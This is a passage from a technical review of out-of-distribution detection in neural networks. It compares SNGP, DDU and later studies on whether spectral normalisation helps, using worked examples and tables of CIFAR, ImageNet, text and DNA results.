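Φ = √(2/D) cos(Wh + b)

With D = 1,024, the inner product of two images' Φ vectors approximates the kernel. The logit for class k is Φᵀβₖ, where βₖ is a vector of learned weights. Since cosines lie between −1 and 1, the length of Φ is at most √2, so the logits are bounded for fixed weights. The earlier result that scaling up an image drives a ReLU network's confidence to 100% therefore does not apply to SNGP, with or without spectral normalisation.

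The next step is to estimate how uncertain the weights βₖ are. SNGP uses the Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian distribution around the trained weights and takes its width from the curvature of the loss. The inverse of the covariance matrix for class k is

Σₖ⁻¹ = I + Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) ΦᵢΦᵢᵀ,

where the sum runs over the training images and pᵢ is the probability of class k that the model gives to image i. The code can compute this in one pass through the data at the end of training.

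Suppose 1,100 training images all have the same vector Φ, of length 1, and the model gives each a probability of 0.9 for class k. Each image adds 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 to the precision in that direction, which raises it from the prior value of 1 to 100. A test image with the same Φ then gets a variance ΦᵀΣₖΦ of 1/100 = 0.01, while one whose Φ is perpendicular and also of length 1 gets a variance of 1. If the model had given the training images a probability of 0.999, the first test image's variance would have been 0.48. The variance therefore depends on the model's confidence in its training images as well as on the test image's distance from them.

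Finally, the model turns the logits and the variance into class probabilities. The 2020 paper draws ten random sets of logits and averages their softmax probabilities. The 2022 paper instead divides the logits by √(1 + λ × variance), where λ is usually π/8. With that value, if one logit is 8 and the other nine are 1, the leading class has a probability of 99.2% when the variance is 0 and 54% when it is 20.

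The 2022 paper uses the maximum softmax probability for its main OOD results. The 2020 paper uses the Dempster–Shafer score, K/(K + the sum of the exponentiated logits), which is high when the logits are low. Energy depends on the same sum, so the two scores rank images identically when computed from the same logits. The variance affects the Dempster–Shafer score only if the logits are adjusted for it first. Neither paper uses the variance itself as the score in its main image results.

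### The two-moons illustration

The two-moons dataset consists of two interlocking crescents of points on a plane, one for each class. The researchers drew 500 training points per class and trained networks with 12 residual layers of 128 units. They coloured the plane by each model's uncertainty and marked a separate cluster of OOD points that were not in the training data.

A deep ensemble was uncertain only near the boundary between the two classes and gave confident predictions for the OOD cluster. Monte Carlo dropout, which averages several test-time passes with random units switched off, did the same. The uncertainty of a network with the Gaussian-process output but no spectral normalisation still largely followed the class boundary. SNGP was confident near the crescents and uncertain elsewhere, much like an exact Gaussian process fitted directly to the points.

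The 2020 figure somewhat favours SNGP because it shows variance for the Gaussian-process models but a measure based on class probabilities for the ensemble and dropout. The supplement uses the probability-based measure for every model, and the class boundary has a stronger influence there. In 2022 the researchers used one probability-based measure throughout and reached the same conclusion.

The example supports the idea that the two parts of SNGP work together. But its inputs have two dimensions, and the first layer expands them to 128, so the network, unlike an image classifier, does not have to discard information.

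### Results on CIFAR

In both papers, the researchers trained Wide ResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and averaged ten runs of each method. Each deep ensemble contained ten networks, and dropout averaged ten passes. They also compared SNGP with DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification), another single-network method. DUQ measures an image's distance from the centre of each class in feature space and discourages collapse by penalising gradients that are too large or too small.

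The 2020 paper reports AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged images that are OOD, and recall is the share of OOD images that the detector flags. Unlike AUROC, AUPR depends on the proportion of OOD images in the test set, so the figures below are not comparable with AUROCs.

| 2020, AUPR (%) | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 vs SVHN | CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 |
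|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 78.1 | 83.5 | 88.2 | 74.5 |
| Dropout | 97.1 | 83.2 | 83.2 | 75.7 |
| Deep ensemble | 96.4 | 88.8 | 88.8 | 78.0 |
| DUQ | 97.3 | 85.4 | 87.8 | 73.2 |
| Spectral normalisation only | 97.4 | 85.9 | 87.9 | 74.5 |
| Gaussian process only | 97.6 | 88.7 | 87.6 | 74.6 |
| SNGP | 99.0 | 90.5 | 92.3 | 80.1 |

SNGP came first on all four tests. It also ran much faster than the ensemble. On CIFAR-10 it took 6.25 milliseconds per image, compared with 38.10 for the ensemble and 3.91 for the plain network.

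The 2022 paper reports AUROC and replaces DUQ's output layer with a Gaussian process, because the original was hard to train with many classes.

| 2022, AUROC (%) | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 vs SVHN | CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 94.6 ± 0.5 | 89.3 ± 0.1 | 79.9 ± 2.0 | 79.5 ± 0.1 |
| Dropout | 93.4 ± 0.4 | 90.3 ± 0.1 | 80.0 ± 1.4 | 79.7 ± 0.2 |
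| Deep ensemble | 94.7 ± 0.2 | 91.4 ± 0.0 | 81.2 ± 0.7 | 81.4 ± 0.1 |
| DUQ with Gaussian process | 93.9 ± 0.7 | 90.0 ± 0.3 | 77.7 ± 2.6 | 78.9 ± 0.2 |
| Spectral normalisation only | 94.5 ± 0.5 | 89.4 ± 0.2 | 79.8 ± 2.3 | 79.3 ± 0.3 |
| Gaussian process only | 96.4 ± 0.6 | 90.2 ± 0.2 | 83.5 ± 2.1 | 79.7 ± 0.1 |
| SNGP | 96.0 ± 0.4 | 90.2 ± 0.3 | 84.6 ± 1.9 | 79.8 ± 0.1 |

In these results, SNGP was better than the deep ensemble at detecting far-OOD images but worse at detecting near-OOD images. An ensemble of SNGP models did better than an ordinary ensemble on all four tests. Training the plain CIFAR-10 network with AugMix, a simpler change that mixes altered copies of each training image, raised its AUROC against CIFAR-100 from 89.3% to 92.3%, above SNGP's 90.2%.

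### What each part contributes

The next table gives the change in percentage points relative to the plain network. The last column gives the effect of adding spectral normalisation to a network that already has the Gaussian process, which is the fairest measure of what spectral normalisation contributes to SNGP.

| Test | Spectral normalisation alone | Gaussian process alone | Both | Spectral normalisation added to Gaussian process |
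|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020: CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | +19.3 | +19.5 | +20.9 | +1.4 |
| 2020: CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | +2.4 | +5.2 | +7.0 | +1.8 |
| 2020: CIFAR-100 vs SVHN | −0.3 | −0.6 | +4.1 | +4.7 |
| 2020: CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 | 0.0 | +0.1 | +5.6 | +5.5 |
| 2022: CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | −0.1 | +1.8 | +1.4 | −0.4 |
| 2022: CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | +0.1 | +0.9 | +0.9 | 0.0 |
| 2022: CIFAR-100 vs SVHN | −0.1 | +3.6 | +4.7 | +1.1 |
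| 2022: CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 | −0.2 | +0.2 | +0.3 | +0.1 |

The 2020 results for the CIFAR-100 model match the theory's prediction. Spectral normalisation and the Gaussian process together add 4 to 6 points, but neither helps alone, because a Gaussian process cannot separate collapsed features and an ordinary output layer does not use well-separated ones. This interaction almost disappears in the 2022 results, where spectral normalisation alone has no measurable effect and the Gaussian process alone does about as well as SNGP.

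The 2022 spreads support this reading. The ranges for SNGP and for the Gaussian process alone overlap on all four tests. The range for the Gaussian process alone is clearly above the plain network's on both CIFAR-10 tests, but the two overlap slightly on CIFAR-100 against SVHN. The captions do not explain the ± figures, but if they are standard deviations over ten runs, the standard error of that 3.6-point gain is about 0.9, so the gain is probably real. The 1.1 points from adding spectral normalisation could easily be chance.

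The 2020 spreads are harder to use. Nearly all the AUPR figures have a spread of ±0.01 (one percentage point), which would put the gains of 4.7 and 5.5 points well outside the spread and the gains of 1.4 and 1.8 points within it. But the 2020 paper also gives the plain network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 as 96.0% ± 0.01. On 10,000 test images, 0.01% is one image, and the accuracies of ten separately trained networks are very unlikely to be that close. The 2022 figure for the same architecture is 95.8% ± 0.19.

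The 19-point gain from spectral normalisation alone also looks suspect. Dropout, DUQ and the Gaussian process all closed the same gap, which suggests that something was wrong with the plain network's SVHN score. The gap no longer appeared in the 2022 results.

Part of the disagreement may come from the detection score. Like energy, the Dempster–Shafer score changes when all logits shift equally, so it could show a benefit that softmax confidence misses. The 2022 paper reports that Dempster–Shafer generally worked better, with an AUROC of 98.4% on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, compared with SNGP's 96.0% in the main table.

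Some evidence suggests that spectral normalisation makes a small but real contribution on CIFAR-100. The 2022 paper repeats the single-model ablation with dropout, with ensembles and with AugMix, giving four comparisons on each test. With SVHN as the OOD data, adding spectral normalisation to the Gaussian process raised the CIFAR-100 model's AUROC by 1.0 to 1.5 points in all four comparisons, but lowered the CIFAR-10 model's by 0.2 to 0.7 points in all four. These comparisons may share training runs, so they are weaker evidence than four independent experiments. The CIFAR-10 ensemble result contradicts the paper's statement that combining the two parts consistently gives ensembles the best OOD performance.

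The constraint may also have had little effect on the weights. If the layers' norms rarely reached 6 during training, a network with spectral normalisation would be almost the same as one without it. The plain network and the one with spectral normalisation alone gave nearly identical results, which is consistent with this but does not prove it.

### Text and DNA

Spectral normalisation helped more on text than on images. On CLINC, a dataset of requests to a digital assistant, the task was to recognise requests that the assistant does not support. The plain BERT model had an AUROC of 89.7%, spectral normalisation alone gave 92.2%, the Gaussian process alone 94.1%, and SNGP 96.9%. A deep ensemble reached 96.4%. Adding spectral normalisation to the Gaussian process therefore gained 2.8 points, nearly three times the one-point spread reported for both the Gaussian process alone and SNGP.

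In the DNA experiment, the researchers trained a network on ten classes of bacteria and tested whether it could identify sequences from 60 other classes as out-of-distribution. AUROC rose from 64.0% to 65.8% with spectral normalisation alone, 65.4% with the Gaussian process alone and 67.2% with both, so spectral normalisation accounted for about half of the gain here.

The theory about preserving distances cannot explain the DNA result, because that network has no residual connections. It has one convolution, a pooling layer and two dense layers, and c was 10. Spectral normalisation also raised the network's accuracy on known bacteria from 84.4% to 85.6%, so the constraint may have helped by reducing overfitting.

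### Tests on perturbed inputs

Both papers tested SNGP on corrupted versions of the CIFAR test sets, made by applying 15 kinds of change, such as noise, blur and pixelation, at five strengths. The 2022 paper added a corrupted version of ImageNet. These tests measured accuracy and calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The corrupted images are all ID, and the model still has to classify them. The main OOD experiments used clean ID and OOD images, so they do not show whether SNGP can separate corrupted ID images from OOD ones, or detect OOD images after corruption.

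The researchers did not report any adversarial attacks either, although the 2020 paper describes the upper bound on stretching as an important condition for adversarial robustness. Zeng and colleagues later attacked SNGP with perturbed OOD images. The minimax argument does not protect against such an attack. Its adversary, nature, chooses the label of an OOD input but cannot alter its pixels, and the solution takes P(ID) as known. An attacker perturbs the pixels of a house number so that the model overestimates P(ID).

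## DDU: spectral normalisation with a density fitted to the features

SNGP changes both a network's hidden layers and its output layer, so its results do not show whether a detector needs both changes. In *Deterministic Neural Networks with Appropriate Inductive Biases Capture Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (2021), Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues asked whether SNGP and DUQ need their special output layers or only well-regularised features. They trained an ordinary softmax classifier with spectral normalisation and then fitted Gaussian distributions to its features, a method they call deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU). The version they published in 2023, *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, adds datasets and architectures.

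DDU beat SNGP on every clean test in the 2023 paper, which suggests that SNGP's special output layer is unnecessary. The case for spectral normalisation is weaker, because the density score usually beat softmax entropy even without it, and adding it improved the density score's results by only zero to five points.

### The procedure

DDU starts with a residual network, trained in the usual way except for a cap c on each layer's spectral norm. An experiment on handwritten digits used c = 3, chosen by cross-validation. If both convolutions in a block reach that cap, the theorem about residual blocks gives no lower bound on distances.

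DDU also makes two smaller changes to keep the features sensitive to the input. Where a residual block halves the height and width of the image, its shortcut has to shrink x to match. The standard shortcut reads only one pixel in each 2-by-2 patch, whereas DDU's averages all four. DDU also replaces ReLU with leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by 0.01 instead of setting them to zero.

After training, one pass through the training images gives the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the features for each class. The density of a new image with features z is

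q(z) = Σ_c π_c N(z; μ_c, Σ_c),

where N is the Gaussian density and π_c is the share of training images in class c. A low density marks the image as OOD. No step requires OOD data, and the density adds little to the cost of a single pass through the network.

*Uncertainty Estimation by Density Aware Evidential Deep Learning* (2024) uses DDU's combination of spectral normalisation and one Gaussian per class. The software library *probly* (2026) includes DDU and describes its features as approximately bi-Lipschitz. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, makes the stronger claim that dividing the weights by their spectral norm sets each layer's Lipschitz constant to 1 and prevents feature collapse. This cap is tighter than c = 3, but it still does not rule out collapse, as the block with g(x) = −x showed.

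### A worked example

Suppose a network has two features and two equally common classes, dogs and trucks. The features have mean (0, 0) for dogs and (4, 0) for trucks, and within each class they are uncorrelated and each have variance 1. The density of each class at distance d from its mean is then exp(−d²/2)/2π, and q is the average of the two densities. Suppose also that the softmax layer has learned the correct boundary, so the "dog" logit exceeds the "truck" logit by 8 − 4z₁, where z₁ is the first feature.

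| Image | Features | Log-density | Probability of "dog" | Softmax entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical dog | (0, 0) | −2.5 | 99.97% | 0.003 |
| Dog half hidden by a truck | (2, 0) | −3.8 | 50% | 0.69 |
| House number | (0, 5) | −15.0 | 99.97% | 0.003 |
| House number after feature collapse | (0, 0) | −2.5 | 99.97% | 0.003 |

A threshold that accepts 99% of the training images would be at a log-density of about −7. With that threshold, DDU flags the first house number and accepts the half-hidden dog, whose high entropy then shows that its label is ambiguous. Softmax entropy alone would wrongly flag the dog and accept the house number, because the softmax layer does not use the second feature and gives the house number as low an entropy as a typical dog. The last row shows feature collapse, which regularising the features is meant to prevent.

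Mukhoti and colleagues also give a more general argument against softmax entropy, based on ensembles. Suppose one network gives a house number a 100% probability of being a dog, and another gives it a 100% probability of being a truck. Their average prediction is 50% for each class, which has an entropy of 0.69, all due to disagreement. For the half-hidden dog, both networks might predict 50% for each class, which gives the same entropy without any disagreement. Each network alone then has lower entropy on the house number than on the dog. Mukhoti and colleagues prove that if the networks' averaged predictions for two inputs have the same entropy, but the networks disagree more about one input, at least one network must give that input the lower entropy. The proof shows that softmax entropy can fail, but not how often it does.

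To check that density measures familiarity, the researchers trained networks on increasing shares of CIFAR-10. As the share rose from 10% to 100%, the average log-density of test images rose from −1,715 to −325, while their softmax entropy fell only from 0.32 to 0.27.

### Results on clean images

The main experiments use Wide ResNet-28-10 and average results over 25 runs. Tiny ImageNet, one of the OOD datasets, is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. The ensemble has five networks without spectral normalisation and uses either the entropy of their average prediction or mutual information, which measures how much they disagree.

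| AUROC (%) | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 vs Tiny ImageNet | CIFAR-100 vs SVHN | CIFAR-100 vs Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network, softmax entropy | 94.4 | 89.4 | 88.4 | 77.4 | 81.5 |
| Plain network, energy | 94.6 | 88.9 | 88.1 | 78.0 | 81.3 |
| DUQ | 93.7 | 85.9 | 86.8 | did not train | did not train |
| SNGP | 94.0 | 91.1 | 90.0 | 85.7 | 78.9 |
| Density on SNGP's features | 96.5 | 90.0 | 90.3 | 87.3 | 79.6 |
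| DDU | 97.9 | 91.3 | 91.1 | 87.5 | 83.1 |
| Ensemble, entropy | 97.7 | 92.1 | 90.1 | 79.5 | 83.0 |
| Ensemble, mutual information | 97.2 | 91.3 | 90.9 | 77.0 | 82.8 |

The row with a density on SNGP's features is the most direct answer to the original question, since it keeps the SNGP network and replaces the Gaussian-process score with the density. This improved four results and made CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 worse by 1.2 points. DDU's features, from a network trained with an ordinary softmax layer, did better than SNGP's on all five tests.

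DDU's lead over SNGP on SVHN may be somewhat inflated, because in 2022 SNGP's developers reported an AUROC of 96.0% for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, two points higher than SNGP's figure here. DDU and the ensemble did about equally well on most tests. DDU was ahead of the ensemble's better score by less than 0.2 points on three tests, behind by 0.8 on one, and ahead by 8 on CIFAR-100 against SVHN, where the plain network was unusually weak.

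The supplement to *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* repeats the five tests with ResNet-50, ResNet-110 and DenseNet-121, again over 25 runs. DDU beat the plain network's softmax entropy every time, by 0.8 to 6.6 points. The score and the constraint both differ in these comparisons, so the results do not show which one helped.

The same is true of the ImageNet results. The OOD dataset was ImageNet-O, which contains images from outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes, selected because a ResNet-50 had classified them with high confidence. Softmax scores do badly on it by design. With ResNet-50, softmax entropy had an AUROC of 51.4%, a three-network ensemble 62.4% and DDU 71.3%. With the larger Wide-ResNet-50-2, the figures were 52.7%, 64.8% and 73.1%.

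### The choice of Gaussian

DDU gives each class its own covariance matrix. An older detector based on the Mahalanobis distance shares one matrix across all classes, which treats them as equally spread out. With the same Wide ResNet features, sharing the matrix reduced AUROC from 91.3% to 82.9% for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, and from 83.1% to 68.9% for CIFAR-100 against Tiny ImageNet. But it raised AUROC against SVHN, from 97.9% to 98.4% for the CIFAR-10 model and from 87.5% to 92.5% for the CIFAR-100 model. The better choice depends on the OOD data, and the choice can matter far more than spectral normalisation did in any of the density results.

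Fitting a separate covariance matrix to each class also requires many images per class. A CIFAR-100 class has 500 training images, fewer than the network's 640 features, so its covariance matrix has no inverse. The usual remedy is to add a small constant to the diagonal, but then the density depends partly on that constant. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 images per class, so this problem does not arise.

### Switching spectral normalisation off

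The supplement compares Wide ResNet-28-10 with VGG-16, an older network without residual connections, each with and without spectral normalisation. The first four columns of figures below are for the Wide ResNet. The first three show the change in AUROC, in percentage points, from a plain network scored by softmax entropy. The fourth shows the effect of adding spectral normalisation when the score is already the density, and the last column shows the same effect for VGG-16.

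| Test | Spectral normalisation alone | Density alone | Both | Spectral normalisation added to density | Same, for VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | −0.39 | +1.64 | +3.42 | +1.78 | +0.37 |
| CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | +0.63 | +1.55 | +1.95 | +0.40 | −0.18 |
| CIFAR-10 vs Tiny ImageNet | +0.65 | +2.20 | +2.65 | +0.45 | −0.15 |
| CIFAR-100 vs SVHN | +7.95 | +10.12 | +10.11 | −0.01 | +0.34 |
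| CIFAR-100 vs Tiny ImageNet | +1.04 | −3.40 | +1.60 | +5.00 | −0.26 |

For the CIFAR-10 model, the density alone accounts for about half of DDU's gain on SVHN and about four fifths on the other two datasets. Spectral normalisation adds the rest, which is small but probably real. The spread on CIFAR-10 accuracy is only ±0.02 points, or two test images. That is plausible as a standard error over 25 runs but too small to be the usual variation between separately trained networks. If the other spreads are also standard errors, the gains from spectral normalisation on the three datasets are each more than five standard errors from zero, and the VGG-16 changes are all about one standard error or less.

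In the two CIFAR-100 tests, spectral normalisation improved the density's results on Tiny ImageNet but not on SVHN. On SVHN, either spectral normalisation or the density alone removed most of the plain network's weakness, and combining them was no better than using the density alone. On Tiny ImageNet, switching from entropy to density reduced AUROC from 81.5% to 78.1% without spectral normalisation, while with it the density reached 83.1%. This is the only one of the five tests in which the density needed the constraint to be useful, as the theory of feature collapse predicts. Another possible explanation is that spectral normalisation helped by changing the size of the features. Rescaling all the features normally leaves the density's ranking of images unchanged, but it can alter the ranking if the code adds a fixed constant to the covariance matrix.

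Mukhoti and colleagues describe the effect of spectral normalisation on the Wide ResNet's density as minimal. The remark dates from the 2021 paper, which covered only CIFAR-10 and found gains of 0.6 points on SVHN and 0.3 on CIFAR-100. It fits those results, but not the five-point gain in the 2023 supplement. Even the small gains matter for the claim that DDU matches an ensemble, because the density fell behind the better ensemble score on four of the five tests without spectral normalisation, but on only one with it.

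The ablation may also have changed more than spectral normalisation. Its networks without spectral normalisation have the same results as the plain baseline. If that baseline used standard shortcuts and ReLU, the gains attributed to spectral normalisation in the table also include the effects of DDU's averaging shortcuts and leaky ReLU. The softmax entropy result on CIFAR-100 against SVHN gives some reason to suspect this. Spectral normalisation alone appears to add eight points, but in the 2022 SNGP paper it changed softmax confidence by −0.1 points on the same test with the same architecture. That paper used c = 6, so a tighter cap in DDU could also explain the difference.

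### Did the residual connections do the work?

Mukhoti and colleagues suggest that residual connections may explain why the Wide ResNet detects OOD images well, since spectral normalisation made little difference on CIFAR-10. Without spectral normalisation, the Wide ResNet's density had an AUROC 3.8 to 11.9 points higher than VGG-16's across the five tests. But the two networks also differ in depth, width and accuracy (96.0% for the Wide ResNet against 93.6% for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, and 80.3% against 73.5% on CIFAR-100). The researchers acknowledged in 2021 that such differences might explain the gap.

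VGG-16's features do not seem to have collapsed in the CIFAR-10 tests. Switching from softmax entropy to density raised its AUROC by 3.5 to 4.1 points, compared with 1.6 to 2.2 for the Wide ResNet, so VGG-16's features must have contained information about OOD images that its softmax layer did not use. The Wide ResNet's advantage on these tests was larger with entropy than with density, so it seems to be a better network in general.

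The ImageNet results fit the explanation better. Density improved on entropy by only 3.7 points, to 54.3%, for VGG-16, but by about 20 points for each of the two residual networks. VGG-16's accuracy was 72.5%, not far below ResNet-50's 74.8%, so weaker classification is unlikely to fully explain its smaller gain. However, the residual networks also had spectral normalisation and VGG-16 did not.

The paper's most striking experiment has the same problem, because it does not include a ResNet-18 without spectral normalisation. The paper trained three networks on Dirty-MNIST, a mixture of ordinary and deliberately ambiguous handwritten digits, and used pictures of clothing as OOD data. The density had an AUROC of 71.4% with LeNet, a small early network, 89.0% with VGG-16 and 99.9% with ResNet-18 plus spectral normalisation. Softmax entropy scored 83% to 84% with all three. The density can therefore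 be excellent or worse than entropy, depending on the network.

A test on the two-moons data comes closer to isolating the residual connections. It compared two networks of four layers with 128 units each, one with residual connections and spectral normalisation and one without residual connections. The density fitted to the first network's features was high only near the data, while the second network did not separate the data from the empty regions. But the paper describes the second network as having no "inductive biases", so that network presumably lacked spectral normalisation too.

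The researchers also write that residual connections make a network sensitive by placing a lower bound on its Lipschitz constant, but the theorem's lower bound requires a tight cap on each block's weights as well. The ablation partly agrees with the theorem. Spectral normalisation improved the density on four of five tests in the Wide ResNet, which has residual connections, but gave no improvement beyond noise in VGG-16, which has none. The averaging shortcuts could produce the same pattern, because VGG-16 has no shortcuts to replace. Removing the residual connections from the Wide ResNet and training it with and without the constraint would be a more direct test.

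## Later experiments that switch spectral normalisation on and off

The ablations by the developers of SNGP and DDU leave the size of the benefit uncertain, partly because other things may have changed along with spectral normalisation. Several other groups have since trained networks with and without spectral normalisation and tested them on clean inputs. It made almost no difference to most detection scores in a standard image classifier with residual connections. The gains were clearest in networks for tabular data, where there is also better evidence of why it helps.

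### A ResNet-18 with two coefficients

*Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* (Steger, Knoll and colleagues, 2024) reports the most direct comparison on images. Its method replaces the last layer of a trained network with ten linear layers, called heads, and uses the disagreement between the heads as a detection score. To test whether the underlying network needed spectral normalisation, Steger, Knoll and colleagues trained ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 without it, and with it at c = 3 and c = 7, and averaged five runs for each setting. All the single-network detectors used the same trained networks.

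| AUROC (%) | CIFAR-100, off | CIFAR-100, c = 3 | CIFAR-100, c = 7 | SVHN, off | SVHN, c = 3 | SVHN, c = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 88.39 | 88.43 | 88.49 | 94.51 | 94.10 | 94.12 |
| Feature density (DDU) | 88.96 | 89.03 | 88.96 | 93.61 | 94.59 | 94.81 |
| Ten ordinary heads | 88.73 | 88.82 | 88.85 | 93.58 | 93.12 | 93.65 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 90.54 | 90.83 | 90.52 | 94.06 | 95.02 | 93.98 |
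| Gaussian process (SNGP) | 86.47 | 88.42 | 86.49 | 87.03 | 94.23 | 86.31 |

In the first four rows, the constraint raised or lowered the CIFAR-100 results by at most 0.3 points and the SVHN results by at most 1.2. The paper's table gives no spreads, but the main experiments, which used a Wide ResNet, give some idea of the noise. In those experiments, the AUROC of softmax entropy had a spread of ±0.26 on CIFAR-100 and ±2.54 on SVHN. If the ResNet-18 results varied as much, the difference between two five-run averages would have a standard error of about 0.16 on CIFAR-100 and 1.6 on SVHN. The experiment therefore rules out even a half-point benefit for softmax entropy on CIFAR-100, but it could easily miss a two-point benefit on SVHN.

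The density's gains of 1.0 and 1.2 points on SVHN may be real. They are close to the 1.8 points in DDU's own ablation, and the Wide ResNet's density had a spread of only ±0.37 on that test. However, the Wide ResNet density's AUROC was 98.6%, and results so close to 100% tend to vary less.

The exception is SNGP, whose AUROC with c = 3 rose by 7.2 points on SVHN and 4.1 on Tiny ImageNet but fell by 2.1 on a dataset of textures. With c = 7, the AUROC was nearly the same as without the constraint. A cap of 3 may be tight enough to affect the weights when a cap of 7 is not, but it would then be odd that the other scores, computed from the same networks, hardly changed. The c = 3 figures also appear in the paper's comparison of architectures, so they may come from separate runs with some other setting changed.

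### How many layers to constrain

*Multi-Label Out-of-Distribution Detection with Spectral Normalized Joint Energy* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger benefit in multi-label classification, where one photograph can contain both a dog and a car. The paper's score, the joint energy, adds up ln(1 + e^logit) over all the labels, and a high total suggests an ID image. With 20 labels, an image scores 0.1 if all its logits are −5, 5.1 if one of them is 5 instead, and 10.1 if two are.

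The researchers took a ResNet-101 pretrained on ImageNet classification and fine-tuned it on PASCAL-VOC, a dataset with 20 kinds of object. They divided the weights of each of the first nine layers by that layer's spectral norm, which corresponds to c = 1. Their main measure was FPR95, the share of OOD images that a detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of ID images, so lower is better. The OOD images came from 20 other ImageNet classes and from a dataset of textures.

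| Layers constrained | ImageNet classes, FPR95 (%) | ImageNet classes, AUROC (%) | Textures, FPR95 (%) | Textures, AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.37 | 93.37 | 6.21 | 97.87 |
| 7 | 48.19 | 89.59 | 6.72 | 98.20 |
| 8 | 30.85 | 92.98 | 4.91 | 98.49 |
| 9 | 28.49 | 93.48 | 5.02 | 98.48 |

The abstract reports a 54% reduction in FPR95 on textures, from 10.87% with an earlier method that also uses joint energy to 5.02%. The researchers' own network already reached 6.21% without spectral normalisation, so spectral normalisation accounts for only 1.2 of the 5.9 percentage points. On the ImageNet classes, it lowered FPR95 by 2.9 points and raised AUROC by 0.1, but AUPR fell from 89.3% to 88.1%.

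Constraining seven layers made detection much worse on the ImageNet classes. Mei and colleagues suggest that a strict limit on the early layers restricts what the network can represent, while a limit on deeper layers helps it learn more general features. But the network with eight constrained layers has the same limit on its first seven, and its FPR95 was 17 points lower than that of the network with seven.

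Chance may be a better explanation. The paper comments that normalising a layer such as average pooling may bring negligible benefit, which suggests that by "layers" it means the main modules of the network. A common implementation of ResNet-101 has nine of these before the classifier, and the ninth is average pooling, which has no weights. If the researchers counted these modules, constraining nine layers is the same as constraining eight. The 2.4-point difference in FPR95 between the two would then be noise, and it is almost as large as the claimed gain of 2.9 points.

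### Small networks

Two studies found improvements in out-of-distribution detection with small networks, where spectral normalisation, or a change made alongside it, also raised classification accuracy. In *Out of Distribution Data Detection Using Dropout Bayesian Neural Networks*, Nguyen, Lu and colleagues (2022) trained LeNet-5 on MNIST with dropout. At test time they kept dropout on and passed each image through the network 32 times. They measured how much the image's features varied between passes, and gave these measurements to a second model along with three scores based on softmax probabilities.

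The researchers trained this second model to detect OOD images using between 10 and 1,000 examples from one OOD dataset, such as pictures of clothing, and tested it on others, such as NotMNIST. They repeated each test 100 times with different examples. Without spectral normalisation, AUROC ranged from 94.9% to 98.9%, and they report that adding it consistently improved detection.

The spectral normalisation constraint also raised the classifier's accuracy after 100 passes through the training data from 98.82% to 99.27%, reducing errors on MNIST's 10,000 test images from 118 to 73. The unconstrained network was slightly more accurate after 10 passes than after 100, so it was probably overfitting. The theorem about preserving distances does not apply to LeNet-5 because it has no residual connections, and reduced overfitting could account for the better detection.

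*Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (2026) compares three versions of a network with three convolutional layers: a plain one, one with spectral normalisation, and one with spectral normalisation and a residual connection. The networks were trained on the first five CIFAR-10 classes, with the other five as near-OOD data. Results are averages over ten runs. The paper does not give the coefficient used for spectral normalisation.

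It tests two kinds of ensemble, each with 32 linear heads on a frozen network. One penalises heads for having similar weights, and the other penalises them for having correlated internal activations. Both score an image by how much the heads disagree. A third score, which needs no labels, comes from 32 linear functions trained to give values near zero on ID features, so large values suggest an OOD image.

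| | Plain | Spectral normalisation | Spectral normalisation and residual connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy (%) | 80.2 | 81.1 | 84.0 |
| Different weights, near-OOD AUROC (%) | 63.7 | 63.8 | 65.9 |
| Different weights, SVHN AUROC (%) | 67.6 | 64.1 | 73.7 |
| Uncorrelated activations, near-OOD AUROC (%) | 57.7 | 59.3 | 63.2 |
| Uncorrelated activations, SVHN AUROC (%) | 54.4 | 57.6 | 62.8 |
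| Label-free score, near-OOD AUROC (%) | 45.6 | 47.3 | 50.5 |
| Label-free score, SVHN AUROC (%) | 30.5 | 31.5 | 20.2 |

On SVHN, spectral normalisation alone lowered one ensemble's AUROC by 3.5 points and raised the other's by 3.2, but the spreads were 3 to 8 points, so neither change is clear. Most of the improvement appeared only when the researchers added the residual connection, which also raised accuracy by almost three points. They did not test a network with the residual connection but without spectral normalisation, so we cannot tell whether spectral normalisation contributed to that improvement.

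The scores were also poor to begin with. The largest gain over the plain network was from 54.4% to 62.8%, but in another experiment in the same paper, softmax confidence from a single plain network of this design reached 72.3% on SVHN. The label-free score was worse than guessing on SVHN in all three versions.

### Distance preservation or ordinary regularisation?

If spectral normalisation helps, it may do so by keeping unlike inputs apart, as intended, or only by reducing overfitting, as many other restrictions on the weights do. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to distinguish these explanations in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*. They used tabular data (rows of measurements, such as the chemical properties of a wine) and the task was to predict a number, so the results may not carry over to image classifiers.

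The benchmark tests uncertainty estimates directly instead of through OOD detection. It keeps the inputs of 13 real datasets but replaces the target values with the output of a randomly drawn function plus noise. Because the researchers know how they drew the function, they can work out which functions remain plausible given the training data, and therefore how uncertain a model should be about each input.

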